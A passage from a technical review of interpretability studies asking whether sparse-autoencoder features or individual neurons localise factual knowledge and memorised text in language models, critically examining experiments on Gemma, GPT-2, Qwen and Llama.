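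However, Chen and colleagues may not have used Gemma Scope throughout. One part of the appendix describes Gemma Scope's JumpReLU design, while another gives training settings for an SAE with a sigmoid, a function that maps every feature's strength to a value between 0 and 1. The main experiments use 36,864 features (four times 9,216), which matches neither of the standard Gemma Scope sizes. If they trained their own SAEs to decode with the transposed encoder, the reconstruction might be adequate.

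The comparison between places in the layer has the same weakness. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction reduces Gemma 2's performance more than replacing an MLP output does, so reconstruction error alone could explain why post-MLP features ranked highest. It cannot explain the whole ranking, because features of the residual stream after attention did worse than features of the MLP activations.

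Chen and colleagues also did not use other SAE features of similar strength as a control, although they did compare SAE features with neurons, random directions and two older statistical methods for splitting up activations. The strongest features on "Heaton Park is located in" may well include some that represent the sentence's grammar or places in general.

### Where the active features cluster

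Chen and colleagues took 500 facts and plotted every selected feature in Gemma 2 2B by its layer and index number. The selected features were concentrated in similar places for SAEs with 9,216 features and with two, four and eight times as many. Over the whole dataset, 89% to 93% of the selected features in the larger SAEs lay where predicted from the smallest SAE. They conclude that features for facts gather in stable regions and split into finer features as the SAE grows. They don't say which layers contain these regions.

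The horizontal axis is puzzling because a feature's index is an arbitrary label. Shuffling an SAE's features wouldn't change what it does, and there is no reason to expect related features to be at matching positions in two SAEs that start training from different random numbers. An overlap of around 90% therefore needs an explanation, such as a shared starting point, but Chen and colleagues suggest only that SAE features may be insensitive to the size of the SAE.

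The cutoff for the vertical axis is 0.3 times the maximum strength over all layers, so a layer with larger activations gets more features through. If the strongest feature has strength 100 at layer 24, the cutoff is 30 everywhere, and a feature of strength 25 at layer 4 is excluded even if it is by far the strongest at that layer. The residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it, which would favour late layers. The bias would be milder with the sigmoid SAE, because its strengths cannot exceed 1 and Chen and colleagues put its inputs on a common scale.

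Even an unbiased plot would not show which layers retrieve the facts, because residual-stream features can carry what earlier layers wrote.

Another experiment tested whether features respond to particular facts. Chen and colleagues picked five relations, including official language and employer, and identified the features and neurons associated with facts of those types. They then fed the model sets of 2,591 facts, raising the share from those relations from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The features were almost inactive at 0% and grew more active with each step, while the neurons were active even at 0% and barely changed between 60% and 100%. This is decent evidence that the features are more selective. But a feature that responds to any sentence about official languages would pass the test without representing any particular country's language, so the features may be selective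 for relations rather than individual facts.

### Erasing invented phone numbers

Chen and colleagues then tried to use features to delete facts. They invented 1,500 private details, divided equally between phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses, and wrote six prompts for each, such as "Casey Thompson's phone number is". They fine-tuned the finished models (trained them a little further) on these details, then tried to remove what the models had learned.

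The neuron method deletes a neuron's entire column from the second matrix of its MLP layer, so the neuron no longer adds anything to the residual stream. The feature method, which Chen and colleagues call FeatureEdit, uses the transposed encoder to see how each selected feature is spread over the neurons. If a neuron's share exceeds 0.1, FeatureEdit sets one weight in that neuron's column to zero. Chen and colleagues present this as a finer edit than removing the whole column. It is unclear which weight is removed, because their formula uses the feature's number as the row number, but the matrix has far fewer rows than there are features. It has one row for each entry of the residual stream, or 2,304 in the 2B model.

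| Measure | FeatureEdit | Neuron method |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: fails on the original prompt | about 0.8 | about 0.65 |
| Generalisation: fails on rephrased prompts | about 0.7 | about 0.25 |
| Locality: still right on unrelated prompts | about 0.7 | about 0.2 |
| Relative change in perplexity (prediction quality on general text) | about 0.1 | about 0.3 |

FeatureEdit does better than the neuron edit on every measure, and by a wide margin on rephrased prompts. After the neuron edit, the model still answered about three quarters of the rephrased questions about the details it was supposed to have lost, but only a fifth of the questions about other things. This is strange, because an edit aimed at a fact should affect that fact more than unrelated ones. Perhaps the model could answer few of the unrelated questions even before the edit, and its earlier scores would settle this.

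The test also provides little evidence about where models store the facts they learn in ordinary training. A short round of fine-tuning on 1,500 invented details may change different weights from those changed by months of training on text about Manchester. A model's failure to answer also doesn't prove that the information is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

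### Separating a city's country from its continent

Chaudhary and Geiger ran a more demanding test than checking whether removing a feature hurts the model's performance. If some features carry the fact that Toronto is in Canada, changing them should change the country and leave Toronto's other attributes alone. They used RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can separate attributes of the same entity, and focused on country and continent.

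Chaudhary and Geiger use activation patching on chosen features. They run GPT-2 small on a prompt about Toronto and one about Tokyo, encode the residual stream at each city's name with an SAE, and replace Toronto's "country" features with Tokyo's. If these features encode the country and not the continent, the model should now place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. When they replace the "continent" features instead, the model should place Toronto in Asia but still in Canada.

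Nobody knows in advance which features are which, so Chaudhary and Geiger let training find out. They give each feature a number m, and the feature's value after the swap is

f = (1 − σ(m/T)) · f_Toronto + σ(m/T) · f_Tokyo

where σ is a sigmoid. At first every feature takes a mixture of the two values. Training adjusts each m so that the model gives the desired answers, while the temperature T falls and pushes σ(m/T) towards 0 or 1. In the end each feature is either swapped or left alone. This learned mask gives an SAE a good chance, because it can pick any combination of features that happens to work.

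The SAE features were compared with neurons and with distributed alignment search (DAS). The "neurons" here are individual entries of the residual stream, whereas those in the work of Chen and colleagues are hidden units of an MLP layer. DAS is the upper benchmark because it learns a rotation of the vector together with the mask, so it can choose the directions that best separate country from continent. DAS trains on this task, while the SAEs learned their features from general text.

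GPT-2 small answers few factual questions correctly, so Chaudhary and Geiger put five worked examples into each prompt and kept only cities whose country and continent the model got right. They also dropped cities with names longer than one token. This left 40 cities and 3,200 swaps, of which they held back 20% for the final test. The score is the average of the accuracy on the attribute that should change and the accuracy on the attribute that should stay the same.

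They tested four public SAEs: a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a standard one by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research. Training for both Apollo SAEs also penalised changes in the model's final predictions, and training for the second ("e2e+ds") penalised changes in later layers too. In each score column of the table, the first number is for changing the country and the second is for changing the continent. The last two columns give the share of correct answers that stayed correct when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation without any swap, again for the two sets of prompts.

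| Units | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Knowledge left, layer 1 | Knowledge left, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries of the vector | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 | 100% | 100% |
| DAS | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 | 95 / 95% | 88 / 90% |
| Bloom SAE | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 | 56 / 47% | 77 / 86% |
| Apollo SAE, e2e | 54 / 52 | 44 / 39 | 67 / 35% | 83 / 61% |
| Apollo SAE, e2e+ds | 59 / 57 | 44 / 40 | 1 / 0% | 84 / 76% |

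The OpenAI SAE performed as well as the individual entries of the vector, and the other three SAEs did worse. DAS did much better than all four, which shows that these layers contain directions for country and continent that the SAEs had not found.

The last columns give the measurement that Chen and colleagues left out. Reconstruction alone, at a single layer of a small model, removed between 5% and nearly all of the model's knowledge about cities, depending on the SAE. These figures do not carry over to Gemma, but they show that r in the earlier calculation can be far below 1. They also mean that three of the four SAEs lost points for both poor reconstruction and mixing up attributes. At layer 1, the second Apollo SAE removed almost all of the model's knowledge, yet the model still gave the right new country in 86% of swaps, which is hard to explain.

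The single entries and the best SAE probably tied at about 72 because neither separated country from continent. Even an empty swap earns points, since it always preserves the attribute that should stay and gets the other one right whenever both cities share it. The mask swapped 89% of the vector's entries at layer 1 to change the country, but only 12% to change the continent. Continent accuracy was still between 46% and 49% in both tasks and at both layers. Copying nearly everything, or nearly nothing, would produce such numbers if a little under half of the city pairs share a continent. The OpenAI SAE showed almost the same pattern, with continent accuracies of 48% to 53%.

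DAS is more informative about layers. Its score stayed near 95 through the first seven layers of GPT-2 small and then fell, which Chaudhary and Geiger attribute to information moving away from the city's name. This fits the account of Geva and colleagues, in which attention carries attributes from the subject to the end of the prompt. The high score at layer 1 doesn't show that the model has looked up the country by then, because a direction that helps identify Tokyo would also pass the test if later layers use it to find "Japan". The test swaps also reused the 40 cities from training, in new pairs, so DAS may have scored well partly by fitting those cities.

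### Newer scores on the same benchmark

The GPT-2 result is early and comes from a small model released in 2019, and SAEs have improved since. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2025, reports two RAVEL scores for larger models. Isolation is the probability that an edit leaves the other attributes unchanged, and causality is the probability that it changes its target. The neurons in this paper are real MLP neurons, and the SAEs reconstruct the output of the same MLP layer.

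| Model and layer | Units | Isolation | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | SAE features | 0.985 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | MLP neurons | 0.952 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | SAE features | 0.993 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | MLP neurons | 0.955 | 0.007 |

The last column shows that edits to features and neurons almost never changed the attribute they were meant to change. The high isolation scores therefore don't show that the edits were precise, because an edit with no effect gets perfect isolation. The margins of error on the causality scores include zero, so those scores don't support a ranking of features and neurons.

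The edits may have failed more because of the layer than because of the units chosen. They change the output of only one middle MLP layer, layer 13. If earlier layers have already put "Japan" into the residual stream, or several layers supply it, then no choice of features in layer 13's output can replace it. This would explain the near-zero causality, though poorly chosen features could also produce it.

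Edits to the residual stream do better. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and one family of ReLU SAEs had RAVEL scores between about 0.61 and 0.66. If this combined score averages its two parts, as Chaudhary and Geiger's does, an edit with no effect would score around 0.5, so these SAEs give some control, but not much. They also had roughly 840 to 1,400 features active at a time, which is too many for a short description. Training on a hundred times more data did not reliably raise the score.

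### Are features better units than neurons?

Both studies rest on the assumption that neurons mix too many concepts to be studied directly. Since late 2025 several groups have challenged this assumption, and their evidence bears on whether a fact that seems to be spread across many neurons really is.

On other tests in the October 2025 comparison, SAE features had only a small lead over neurons. A language model wrote a description of each feature or neuron, then used it to predict where the unit would be active. In Gemma 2 2B, these predictions scored 0.78 for SAE features and 0.71 for neurons. Keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token raised the neurons' score to 0.77, while neurons from a network with random weights scored 0.68. A human judge looked at 50 units of each kind without knowing their origin, and could make sense of 15 SAE features and 14 neurons. One judge and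 50 units of each kind are limited evidence, but all these differences are far smaller than the fourfold advantage in interpretability that Chen and colleagues had reported for features.

The researchers compared the 9,216 neurons of one layer with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate an MLP layer with sparse features. Only 527 pairs pointed in nearly the same direction, and 41% of the neurons had no feature even roughly aligned with them. The comparison cannot show whether the transcoder had broken neurons down into simpler parts or had produced features that the network does not use.

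In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a much stronger claim for neurons. Its author, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. On this view, most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one idea and expanded from it. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If Cammarata is right, researchers may not need a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to interpret the first.

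Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the 90% figure, which depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University, who helped create RAVEL, considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings.

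In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks, prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Using these, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a given passage, compared with random text.

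A small share of active neurons can still be a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Clearer neurons would therefore not make a fact local, because its answer could still depend on thousands of them.

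The most direct evidence on facts comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the prompt concerns a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it concerns the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs look unrelated, but its output is the same in both cases. It holds neither fact on its own, because something earlier in the model has to recognise that the answer is "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

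Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. A neuron's layer therefore does little to limit what it can contribute, which agrees with what Hase and colleagues suggested about facts. To make a model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons. Most of these represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret what each one contributed even though no small group of them held the answer.

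## Features and neurons that recognise known entities

A model could have a neuron or feature for the subject of a fact even if no single neuron holds the fact itself. Researchers have found SAE features that activate on known entities of many types, and neurons that activate strongly on one particular entity. These are the best candidates so far for localised knowledge, but recognising an entity such as Angela Merkel is a different task from recalling a fact about her, such as her mother tongue.

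### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2025) drew about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete prompts about these entities, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

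They then ran the Gemma Scope SAEs on the residual stream at the last token of each name and scored every feature at every layer:

separation = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

A feature active on 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown-entity features.

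In the 2B model, the best scores rise until about layer 9 and then level off, perhaps because later layers carry forward a distinction made earlier. The features that work for all four types of entity are also in the middle layers, with the most general known-entity feature at layer 13 and the most general unknown-entity feature at layer 15. The unknown-entity feature responds to slightly altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

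As a check, the researchers tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature was active on 6% of them and the unknown-entity feature on 53%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures for the equivalent features were 13% and 76%. The features' correlation with token probability was at most 0.07, which suggests that they don't merely track how predictable a name's tokens are.

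### Refusals and invented answers

The chat version of Gemma 2 sometimes declines to answer questions about entities it doesn't know. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 such questions while steering with these features, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four types of entity, and also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly, and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. It did sometimes make Gemma invent an answer. The unsteered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but the steered model called him a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

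A known-entity feature cannot contain a person's birthplace or birth date, as the invented birthday helps to show. The feature is active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and each time it adds the same direction to the residual stream, varying only in strength. This direction cannot encode that James was born in Akron, because the feature also adds it for known players born in Chicago. Other information at the name's position must distinguish these players. For Wilson Brown there was no birth date to retrieve, so the steered model made one up.

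The feature seems instead to affect whether later layers extract information about the entity. In Gemma 2 2B, two attention heads in layers 18 and 20 extract attributes from the name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the other promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. The evidence is weaker for the 9B model, where the top unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, compared with nine of ten in the 2B model.

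### The same features at natural strengths

The steering in the refusal experiment was very strong. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation it was added to, and a push of that size may trigger behaviour that the feature doesn't normally cause. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested the same two Gemma features at strengths that occur on real questions. They paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the feature's strength from one question to the other:

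installation = (change in refusals on known entities after copying in the strength from unknown ones) / (natural difference in refusals)

For example, a model might refuse 10% of questions about known entities and 80% about unknown ones, a difference of 70 points. If copying the strength raises refusals on known entities to 17%, installation is 7/70, or 0.1. Che and Li also made the reverse swap and tested whether restoring a feature undoes the effect of an earlier disturbance.

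They reproduced the strong steering effect, but copying either feature's natural strengths transferred only a small fraction of the natural difference. The test could detect such effects, since a separately fitted direction for refusing instructions passed it. In another experiment, they asked the model about an entity under a rare alias and set the known-entity feature to its strength on the common name. Accuracy did not rise to the level for the common name, so at natural strengths this feature does not even let the model retrieve facts that it can state under the common name.

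This is hard to reconcile with another result from Ferrando and colleagues. They altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction, and the chat model then refused far less often. The results possibly differ because this edit acts at every layer and position, whereas Che and Li changed the feature at one layer, at the name. The model may also use the direction at layers or positions that Che and Li did not test.

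A model can also have a familiarity signal without refusing to answer questions about unfamiliar names. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes on 12 models to distinguish real Polish people and cities from invented ones, and the probes worked in every model family. Yet only Gemma-4-12B declined to answer questions about unfamiliar names. Qwen3-14B answered confidently and was usually wrong. In Gemma-4-12B, adding or subtracting a single familiarity direction at layer 30 changed the refusal rate from 24% to 100% for well-known entities and from 73% to 0% for unknown ones. These results place a recognition signal at a particular depth, but stopping a model from refusing does not give it any new facts.

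### Neurons for a single entity

A neuron that is active only for Barack Obama would be a better candidate for storing facts about him. The equivalent in neuroscience is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical cell that responds only to one's grandmother. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for such neurons in the MLP layers of seven models, using 200 popular entities. Their clearest results come from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers.

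They gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as z, its distance from the neuron's average over 399 generic prompts, measured in standard deviations. Each neuron's score was

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z across the prompts about the entity)

The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate for that entity. A neuron with a mean of 10 scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2, but only 20 if its standard deviation is 5. The score therefore favours neurons that respond strongly to the name regardless of the question about it.

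For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. Obama's was in layer 2 and Paris's was in layer 1. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, as did the name "Paris" in several scripts, and "FBI" shared its neuron with the agency's full name. These neurons therefore respond to more than one string of tokens. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) independently supports early recognition. In five models, it found information about an entity's identity concentrated in a small number of dimensions in early layers, though a few dimensions are not the same as one neuron.

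However, Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can score highly just because its two z values are nearly equal. A neuron with z values of 5.00 and 5.02 scores about 2,500, while one with values of 20 and 24 scores only 242. Qwen2.5-7B has roughly half a million MLP neurons, so some will have nearly equal values by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain most of the selected neurons, because the same search in the chat version of the model picked the same neuron for 190 of the 200 entities.

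The score may also favour early layers, where neurons vary less from prompt to prompt because little of the surrounding text has reached the name's position. The formula also doesn't penalise a neuron for responding to other entities. Japan shares its neuron with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers took their measurements at that word, so some of these neurons may respond to the word rather than to the entity.

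### Switching the neuron off, and on without the name

To test whether the model depends on these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by factors from 1 down to −3. At −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for such selective loss.

Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 is a harsher intervention than ablating it. If the activation is normally 10, ablation lowers it by 10, while multiplying by −3 lowers it by 40, to −30. The neuron then adds the opposite of its usual contribution to the residual stream, at three times the size, which could spoil the answers even if the model normally relies on it only a little. The Trump comparison is also a weak test, because a neuron that is almost inactive on Trump stays almost inactive when multiplied by −3,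 so his facts should survive. A stricter control would add a random vector of the same size to the residual stream at Obama's name.

In the second, more impressive experiment, the researchers replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the activations at X to the average over many entities, then switched on the neuron for the missing person. They counted a success if the first token of a right answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. The test covered 109 questions that the model had answered correctly by this standard with the name present.

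| What the researchers supplied at X | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| The average entity only | 1.8% |
| The average entity and another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| The average entity and the right neuron | 63.3% |

One neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities, and using several neurons raised this only to 42. Setting one neuron's activation at one position can therefore make the model answer as if the name were in the prompt.

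As Yona and colleagues acknowledge, the success rate may be optimistic. For each entity they tried nine multipliers from 1 to 200 and kept the best. The largest could push the neuron far outside its natural range, which is the problem Che and Li identified with steering. Yona and colleagues also tested few relations, and a measure based on the first token can miss problems with longer answers. They chose popular entities, so the results may not extend to obscure ones.

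The results also vary greatly between models. In the table below, an entity passes the injection test if switching on up to five of its neurons recovers at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly beats the controls.

| Model | Passed the ablation test, out of 200 | Also passed the injection test | Share of all 200 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
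| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

Even in the best model, the full pattern holds for just over a third of a list of famous names. In model families other than Qwen, the top neurons were generally in deeper layers and more spread out.

### Access point or store

Yona and colleagues call these neurons "access points" to facts, and their experiments cannot show that the neurons are anything more. For example, there are two ways the neuron in layer 2 could support the facts that Obama's wife is Michelle, that he was born in Hawaii and that he is a Democrat.

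It could store facts. The vector it adds to the residual stream would then contain directions for "Michelle", "Hawaii" and "Democrat", which attention heads could copy to the end of the prompt. This is possible in principle, since the vector has thousands of entries.

The neuron could instead be an access point. It would add a direction that means only "this is Barack Obama", and later MLP layers would respond by adding his wife, birthplace and party. The facts would then be in the weights of those later layers, possibly many of them. This fits the account of Geva and colleagues, in which MLP layers add attributes to the representation of the name before attention reads them.

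Disabling the neuron removes all three facts, whether the neuron stores them or only identifies the entity so that the model can retrieve them from elsewhere. Losing many facts at once therefore doesn't show that the neuron stores them. Switching the neuron on without the name restores all three facts in both cases.

A further test could separate the two by switching on the Obama neuron at X while fixing the outputs of all later MLP layers at that position to the values they had when the neuron was off. Attention could still read whatever the neuron itself added.

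| Intervention | Neuron is a store | Neuron is an access point |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the neuron at the name | All three facts lost | All three facts lost |
| Switch it on at X | All three facts restored | All three facts restored |
| Switch it on at X with later MLP outputs held fixed | Facts still restored | Facts not restored |

The test needs a control, because holding so many layers fixed might stop the model from answering anything. Researchers could take the vector at Obama's name from a middle layer of a normal run, after the model has added the attributes, and copy it to X. If the model then answers correctly with the same MLP outputs held fixed, its attention heads can still read the facts. A failure with the neuron alone would then suggest that the neuron is an access point.

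Meng and colleagues ran a similar experiment in GPT-2 XL and found that restoring an early layer had little effect when they held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. This favours the access-point interpretation, but they restored whole activations and used a different model. Training a probe on the neuron's output would be less informative, because a probe trained on examples about Obama could itself learn to associate the code for Obama with Hawaii.

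Yona and colleagues also describe one case of changing a fact. They optimised a vector to add at Obama's name in the neuron's layer, so that the model would name a different woman as his wife while keeping other facts about him. Such a vector could alter a stored fact, but it could equally redirect the later lookup or override its result, as ROME can.

### Lost access after fine-tuning

A model can also lose access to facts it still stores. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) studied this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on questions and answers. Each model had seven training sets of equal size, in which the share of facts new to that model ranged from 0% to 100%. Training on new facts damaged recall of other facts. Llama answered 33.3% of the evaluation questions correctly after training only on facts it already knew, but 17.8% after training only on new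 ones.

The researchers then looked for SAE features whose activity rose or fell steadily as the share of new facts grew. They examined only the middle layer of each model, such as layer 15 of 32 in Llama, citing earlier work that places factual associations there. Their results therefore cannot show which layers hold newly learned facts, or whether the middle layers matter more than others.

Steering with one such feature raised Llama's accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%, about two-fifths of the way back to 33.3%. Of the questions that steering corrected, the version trained only on known facts also got 72% to 87% right, depending on which of the three models was tested. Dimakopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning had partly blocked access to facts instead of erasing them. They add that steering does not show that these features caused the forgetting, because the most effective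 steering strengths moved activations two to four times as far as fine-tuning had.

Another possible explanation is that steering nudged the model towards naming countries. A common answer such as the United States is often right for questions about countries, and the version trained on known facts would get many of those questions right too. With one Llama feature that is active on cities and countries, 56.5% of the recovered answers were correct answers to "Which country was [E] created in?" that the version trained on known facts also gave. Such questions make up only about 9% of the training data from which the researchers drew their sets.

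## Memorised text: steering and suppressing features at different layers

A single wrong token can spoil a recitation, so it is easy to stop a model from reciting a passage. Doing so by changing a layer or feature is therefore weak evidence that the layer or feature helped store the passage.

### Steering with random features

Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, asked the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, for the first few lines of 40 famous books, most of them novels. While the model answered, they steered it with a single SAE feature:

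h′ = h + αβd

Here d is the feature's direction, α is the feature's highest recorded activation, and β is the steering strength. The experiment had 100 runs, each with a randomly drawn layer (9, 20 or 31), feature (one of 131,072 at that layer) and strength (from −100 to 100). Each run also included an unsteered answer for comparison. The features were not filtered in any way, so they were not chosen for any connection with the books.

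An answer's score is the number of words in the longest sequence it shares with the true opening, in the same order but with gaps allowed, divided by the number of words in the opening. *1984* begins "It was a bright cold day in April". If a model wrote "It was a cold morning in London", the shared sequence would be "It was a cold in", which is five of the eight words, so the score would be 0.63. An invented opening can therefore score well above zero.

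The scores were highest when the strength was near zero and fell clearly once it passed 50 in either direction. This happened at all three layers, and the researchers found no single feature that caused an unusually large fall. They conclude that any perturbation of this kind changes what the model is likely to write and so reduces recitation.

The examples for the first Harry Potter book show what the model wrote in place of the memorised text. Steered with a feature for Shakespearean phrases at layer 20, it wrote mock-Elizabethan verse, and with a feature for San Francisco it began with a chilly morning in that city. A feature for cats at layer 9 produced sentences about the word "meow". With a feature for rhyme at strength −64, the model still described a proud Mr Dursley of number four, Privet Drive, but not in the book's wording, so at least that much of the content was still in the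 network.

Steering also damaged the model's other abilities, most of all at the earliest layer:

| Layer steered | Perplexity ratio | Paraphrase: BERTScore | Paraphrase: METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 59.4 | 33.6 |
| 9 | 2.17 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 1.80 | 46.0 | 17.6 |
| 31 | 1.79 | 50.3 | 21.9 |

The perplexity ratio measures how much harder the steered text is for GPT-2 to predict than the unsteered text, so higher is worse. The last two columns score the model's paraphrases of 50 news sentences, where higher is better. BERTScore compares meanings, and METEOR compares words while allowing for synonyms. Layers 20 and 31 are level on perplexity, but the paraphrases scored better at layer 31. I trust the paraphrase scores more, because repetitive text is easy to predict even when it is bad.

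The table probably understates the damage at the strengths that stop recitation, because it averages over weak and strong steering. About half of the runs should have had a strength between −50 and 50. If the METEOR score stayed at 33.6 in those runs, the more strongly steered half must have averaged only about 10 at layer 31, where the overall mean was 21.9. At layer 9 the same calculation gives a negative score, which is impossible, so even fairly weak steering must have lowered the score there.

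With steering at layer 31, scores on short-answer tests of date questions, logical deduction and spotting sarcasm stayed near the unsteered level at every strength. At layers 9 and 20, they dropped once the strength passed 50. A small loss of accuracy on each token could explain why steering at layer 31 disrupted recitation but barely changed the short answers, since choosing an answer takes only a token or so and reciting a few lines of a novel takes dozens. These results therefore don't show that steering at layer 31 affects recitation specifically.

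Suri and colleagues recommend steering late layers at strengths between 50 and 100. They suggest that early layers handle grammar and basic structure, which are easily disrupted, and that late layers handle more abstract content. It may also be that a change at layer 9 passes through 32 further layers, each of which can amplify the disturbance, compared with only ten for a change at layer 31. Under either explanation, the layers differ in how much unintended disruption steering causes, which is not evidence of where the model stores the openings of novels.

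### A control for claims about storage

This experiment is useful as a control because the features were chosen at random. A feature for San Francisco is not a plausible place to store the opening of a Harry Potter book, yet the model did not recite that opening when steered with it. A researcher who had tried only a layer 20 feature that seemed linked to the book would have seen the same failure and could have reported that layer 20 stores the text.

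As with ablation, a drop in recitation is evidence about a particular feature only if it is larger than the drop from steering random features at the same layer and strength. The model must also keep as much of its general ability as it does with random features, because otherwise steering the chosen feature may have impaired the model more overall.

Some features could still matter for a particular book, because the runs sampled only 100 of the 393,216 features in the three SAEs. Even if 20 features were crucial to one passage, 100 random draws would include one of them only about 0.5% of the time. Layer, feature and strength also changed together from run to run, so a crucial feature would have been hard to recognise even if it had been sampled.

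### Choosing features for memorised hardware designs

In *CircuitGuard*, Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues (2025) chose their features deliberately. They worked with register-transfer-level code, which describes a digital circuit by how data move between its registers. If a chip company fine-tunes a model on its own designs, the model may reproduce them for outsiders.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 hardware modules from open-source collections. They marked 300 of these as proprietary, such as cryptographic cores, to stand in for company secrets. They kept another 100 modules out of the training. They then trained SAEs on layers 18 to 28, ran 100 of the proprietary-marked modules and the 100 held-out modules through the model, and compared each feature's average strength on the two groups:

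Δ(ℓ, i) = |average of f_i on proprietary-marked modules − average of f_i on held-out modules|

If Δ exceeded a threshold, they called feature i of layer ℓ "memorization-critical". The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so a feature that averages 4.0 on the proprietary-marked modules and 0.5 on the held-out ones has a Δ of 3.5, and so does a feature with those averages reversed. Some of the selected features may therefore be more active on modules outside the training set, which would be unexpected if they reflected memorisation.

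To suppress the selected features as the model generates code, the researchers scale each of them down and leave the others unchanged:

f_i′ = (1 − α) f_i

Setting α to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 is ordinary ablation. The search found 275 features, about 0.15% of those in the 11 SAEs. Elsewhere the paper gives the number as 1,552, also over 11 layers, and doesn't explain the difference.

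### Recounting the features by layer

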